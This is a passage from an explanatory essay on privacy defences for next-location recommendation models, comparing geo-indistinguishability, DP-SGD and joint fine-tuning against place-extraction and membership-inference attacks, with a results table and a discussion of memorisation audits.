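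A procedure that never keeps the original location cannot satisfy geo-indistinguishability. If it replaced Hanna's location with the gym, an attacker could rule out the gym as her true location. The same replacement would be possible if she had been at the clinic, and no finite ε_g allows an output that is possible from one true location but impossible from another.

A control experiment would separate the effect of moving a place from the effect of the guarantee. The company could replace each favourite with its nearest neighbour, without any randomness. The exact-match attack would then almost always fail, but an attacker who knew the rule could narrow the true place down to one or two candidates. Until someone runs such a control, the 1% is good evidence that relocation defeats an attacker who takes the model's answer literally, but weak evidence for geo-indistinguishability.

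It is also unclear whether the study drew noise once for each place or again for each visit. Its description, "replace each sensitive POI [point of interest] with its nearby location", fits a single replacement per place, which gives an attacker no set of different noisy locations to average. The measured protection probably applies to that design, so it is not good evidence that people are protected when their phones add fresh noise at every visit.

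### Counting near misses

Cai and colleagues also measured how often the protected models predicted a place within 400 metres of a user's real favourite. The model trained on replaced places did this more often than the JFT model. They present this as an advantage, because a recommendation one street away may still be useful.

It is equally useful to an attacker. At an ε_g of 0.01, a noisy point lies within 400 metres of the true place 91% of the time, so an attacker who extracts the false favourite usually learns the right neighbourhood. At 0.05, the false favourite may well be on the same block.

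The two defences therefore look equally protective if only exact matches count, but JFT protects better if near misses count too. The drop from 30% to 1% makes no difference to an employer who wants to know which district Hanna sleeps in. The company has to choose between limiting what an attacker learns and giving users better suggestions.

A more informative test would report how often the attacker's guess falls within 50, 100, 200 and 400 metres of the true location, and repeat the attack on people outside the training data. Researchers could compare these rates with the theoretical limits, such as 4.8% within 50 metres for a single record in the running example. A higher rate would suggest extra knowledge, repeated reports or an error in the defence. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using an exact-match score.

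### Routes and membership

Every defence Cai and colleagues tested worked well against the extraction of whole routes. Extracting a route requires a chain of correct guesses, and even a modest reduction in memorisation can break it. For a company worried only about this attack, weight penalties or early stopping might be enough.

Membership inference was much harder to prevent. JFT could protect a chosen 30% of routes with a small loss of accuracy, but protecting all of them caused a large loss. For user-place pairs, no defence worked without an unreasonable loss of accuracy. When JFT covered all pairs, the attack caught fewer than 20% of true members at a false-alarm rate of 10%, where random guessing would catch 10%. This improved privacy substantially, but accuracy fell sharply. Covering only 30% of the pairs still reduced accuracy by 20%.

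The difference comes from how much the company has to mask. Protecting a favourite place masks one place per user, while protecting all pairs masks nearly everything. Cai and colleagues suggest that masking leaves gaps between the remaining places, so the model learns false sequences in the first phase that private fine-tuning cannot correct.

They did not test geo-indistinguishability against membership inference, because it changes the training data and so does not fit the idea of a record being in or out. That is a good reason to leave it out of a test of whether Hanna's trace was present at all, but it is less convincing for the pair "Hanna, clinic". Moving one record from the clinic to the gym turns that pair into "Hanna, gym", and geo-indistinguishability limits how well anyone can tell these two cases apart. In a suitable test, the attacker would have to choose between the two pairs.

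The other available test of membership inference concerns location inside buildings. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Indoor Location Models*, Moghtadaiee, Fathalizadeh and Alishahi (2024) trained models to work out which room or corridor a phone is in from the strength of Wi-Fi signals. Across three datasets, an attacker who knew the type of model could tell training records from others about 74% of the time. On one dataset, an attacker who did not know the type did about as well.

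They then used the program PrivSyn to replace the training data with synthetic data that satisfies standard differential privacy, at an ε of 1, 5 or 10. This made the attack less accurate, especially at smaller values of ε. The defence worked better against the attacker who did not know the type of model.

This supports the general idea of adding noise before training, since everything after the synthetic data is post-processing, but it is only indirect evidence about location traces. The records are measurements of signal strength, often taken by surveyors at fixed points, so confirming one reveals little about anybody's movements. Moghtadaiee and colleagues also measured only the attack, not how well the protected models located a phone. The same three researchers had adapted geo-indistinguishability to indoor positions in 2023, but used standard differential privacy here.

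### Training on traces with noise in every record

The literature still lacks the most relevant measurement, which is the accuracy of a next-location model trained on traces with planar Laplace noise added to every record. Studies of geo-indistinguishability usually measure the loss of positional accuracy as the distance between true and reported positions. Santos and colleagues do this too, and don't retrain their movement predictor on the noisy reports.

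The effect of the noise on the training labels gives a rough idea of what such a test would find. Suppose the model predicts 500-metre squares, Hanna's flat is in the middle of one, and her phone uses the running ε_g. About 58% of her reports from home fall in the correct square, and no neighbouring square receives more than about 11%. With more than a thousand reports, the correct square is clearly the most common, so a model with her identifier can learn to predict it almost as well as if the data were exact.

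The clinic is different, especially if the model predicts named places. If places are 100 metres apart, each noisy report has a 6% chance of landing on the right one. Ten visits produce fewer than one correct label on average, so the model has little chance of learning that Hanna goes to the clinic rather than a neighbouring place. It could still learn that she travels to that part of the city on Thursdays.

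Noise should reduce accuracy most at rarely visited places and least at home, because the model recovers a place by averaging the noisy points recorded there. Privacy protection follows the same pattern, since the same averaging can help an attacker. High accuracy in a model trained on noisy traces might therefore mean mainly that the model has learned where people live.

The figure would also depend on the test data. If the company has only noisy records, it has to test the model on those. A model that knew Hanna's home square perfectly could score nearly 100% on exact records of her nights at home, but at most 58% on noisy ones. Researchers would need a separate set of exact traces from people who agreed to provide them, and would have to keep those traces from influencing the choice of model.

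### The results side by side

The next table brings together the measured results. A dash means that the study states no figure for that entry.

| Defence | Parameter and unit | Privacy unit | Attack | Result | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD on all data (Cai and colleagues) | ε = 5, δ = 0.001; no physical unit | One training example | – | – | Top-10 accuracy from 71% to 4.97% |
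| Replacement of each user's most visited place (Cai and colleagues) | ε_g = 0.01 or 0.05, apparently per metre | One place for each user | Most visited place, exact match | From 30% to about 1% | About 10% |
| JFT on each user's most visited place (Cai and colleagues) | ε = 1 or 5, δ = 0.001; no physical unit | Masked details of a training example | Most visited place, exact match | From 30% to about 1% | About 10%, slightly less than replacement |
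| JFT on all user-place pairs (Cai and colleagues) | As above | As above | Membership of a pair | Catches under 20% of members at 10% false alarms | Large |
| JFT on 30% of user-place pairs (Cai and colleagues) | As above | As above | Membership of a pair | – | 20% |
| JFT on 30% of routes (Cai and colleagues) | As above | As above | Membership of a route | Effective for the chosen routes | Small |
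| PrivSyn synthetic data (Moghtadaiee and colleagues) | ε = 1, 5 or 10; no physical unit | One signal record | Membership of a record | Below the original 74% or so, and lower for smaller ε | – |

Comparing the 4.97% with the 10% loss would be unfair to DP-SGD, which protected every detail of every training example, while the replacement method changed one place per user and left the rest exact. A fair comparison would either add noise to all records or restrict private training to the same favourites. The JFT result comes close to the second option, and the two approaches had similar accuracy there.

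Even that comparison does not match the strength of the guarantees. An ε of 5 and an ε_g of 0.05 per metre give the same limit for a move of 100 metres. The replacement method has the tighter formal limit for shorter moves, and JFT has the tighter one for longer moves. If ε is 1 and ε_g is unchanged, the limits are equal at 20 metres. The privacy units also differ. A replacement drawn once covers all visits to a favourite place, whereas JFT's guarantee weakens if the same place appears in many of a user's training examples.

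The attack results are also hard to compare because they use different scales. One is the success rate at naming one place among thousands, another is the share of members caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, and the third is the accuracy of a yes-or-no guess. A fall from 74% on the third could be a larger or smaller gain in privacy than a fall from 30% on the first. All the outdoor results come from one recommender and one city, with about 60 check-ins per user. Hanna's half-hourly trace has over 3,000 records, which would give both the model and the attacker many more records to average.

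### Auditing a protected model

The memorisation audit by Kouam and colleagues could fill some of these gaps, because it measures how strongly a model has memorised each trajectory without depending on a particular attack. They describe it as a tool for evaluating defences, but ran it only on unprotected models. No published study appears to have applied it to a model trained with DP-SGD or on geo-indistinguishable data.

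Building the reference sets took between 6 and 70 minutes per dataset, so computing time is not an obstacle. Kouam and colleagues have released their code, but the audit would need changes for each type of defence.

The audit trains each model on only 2,000 trajectories, which is a problem for DP-SGD because it needs many examples for the common patterns to stand out from the noise it adds. A model that learned nothing would show no memorisation and so get an excellent privacy score. The tester would have to train on far more trajectories and report accuracy next to the memorisation scores.

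Input noise interferes with the reference sets because the audit matches people by their movements. With the running value of ε_g and 500-metre squares, the noise would make more than half of the half-hourly steps in a night at home look like moves to another square, so noisy trajectories would have no good match among exact ones.

The tester would also have to decide which trajectory to score. Comparing Hanna's noisy trajectory with other people's noisy trajectories would show whether the model had memorised the data it received, which geo-indistinguishability allows. Comparing her true trajectory with other people's true trajectories would show whether the model had recovered her real movements through the noise. The second comparison is the one that matters for privacy, and a model could memorise her noisy trajectory without recovering her true one.

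Kouam and colleagues suggest using the audit to decide whose data needs more protection, with more noise or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) for the people a model memorises most. These are mainly people with regular habits, so a company that followed the audit alone might add noise to Hanna's commute and leave her rarer clinic visits exposed to membership inference.

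Such protection may not reduce accuracy for other people, since stronger memorisation in the audit was associated with worse predictions for others who move in a similar way. But Cai and colleagues conclude that recommenders depend on memorising each user's patterns, so removing the patterns specific to Hanna would probably make her own recommendations worse.
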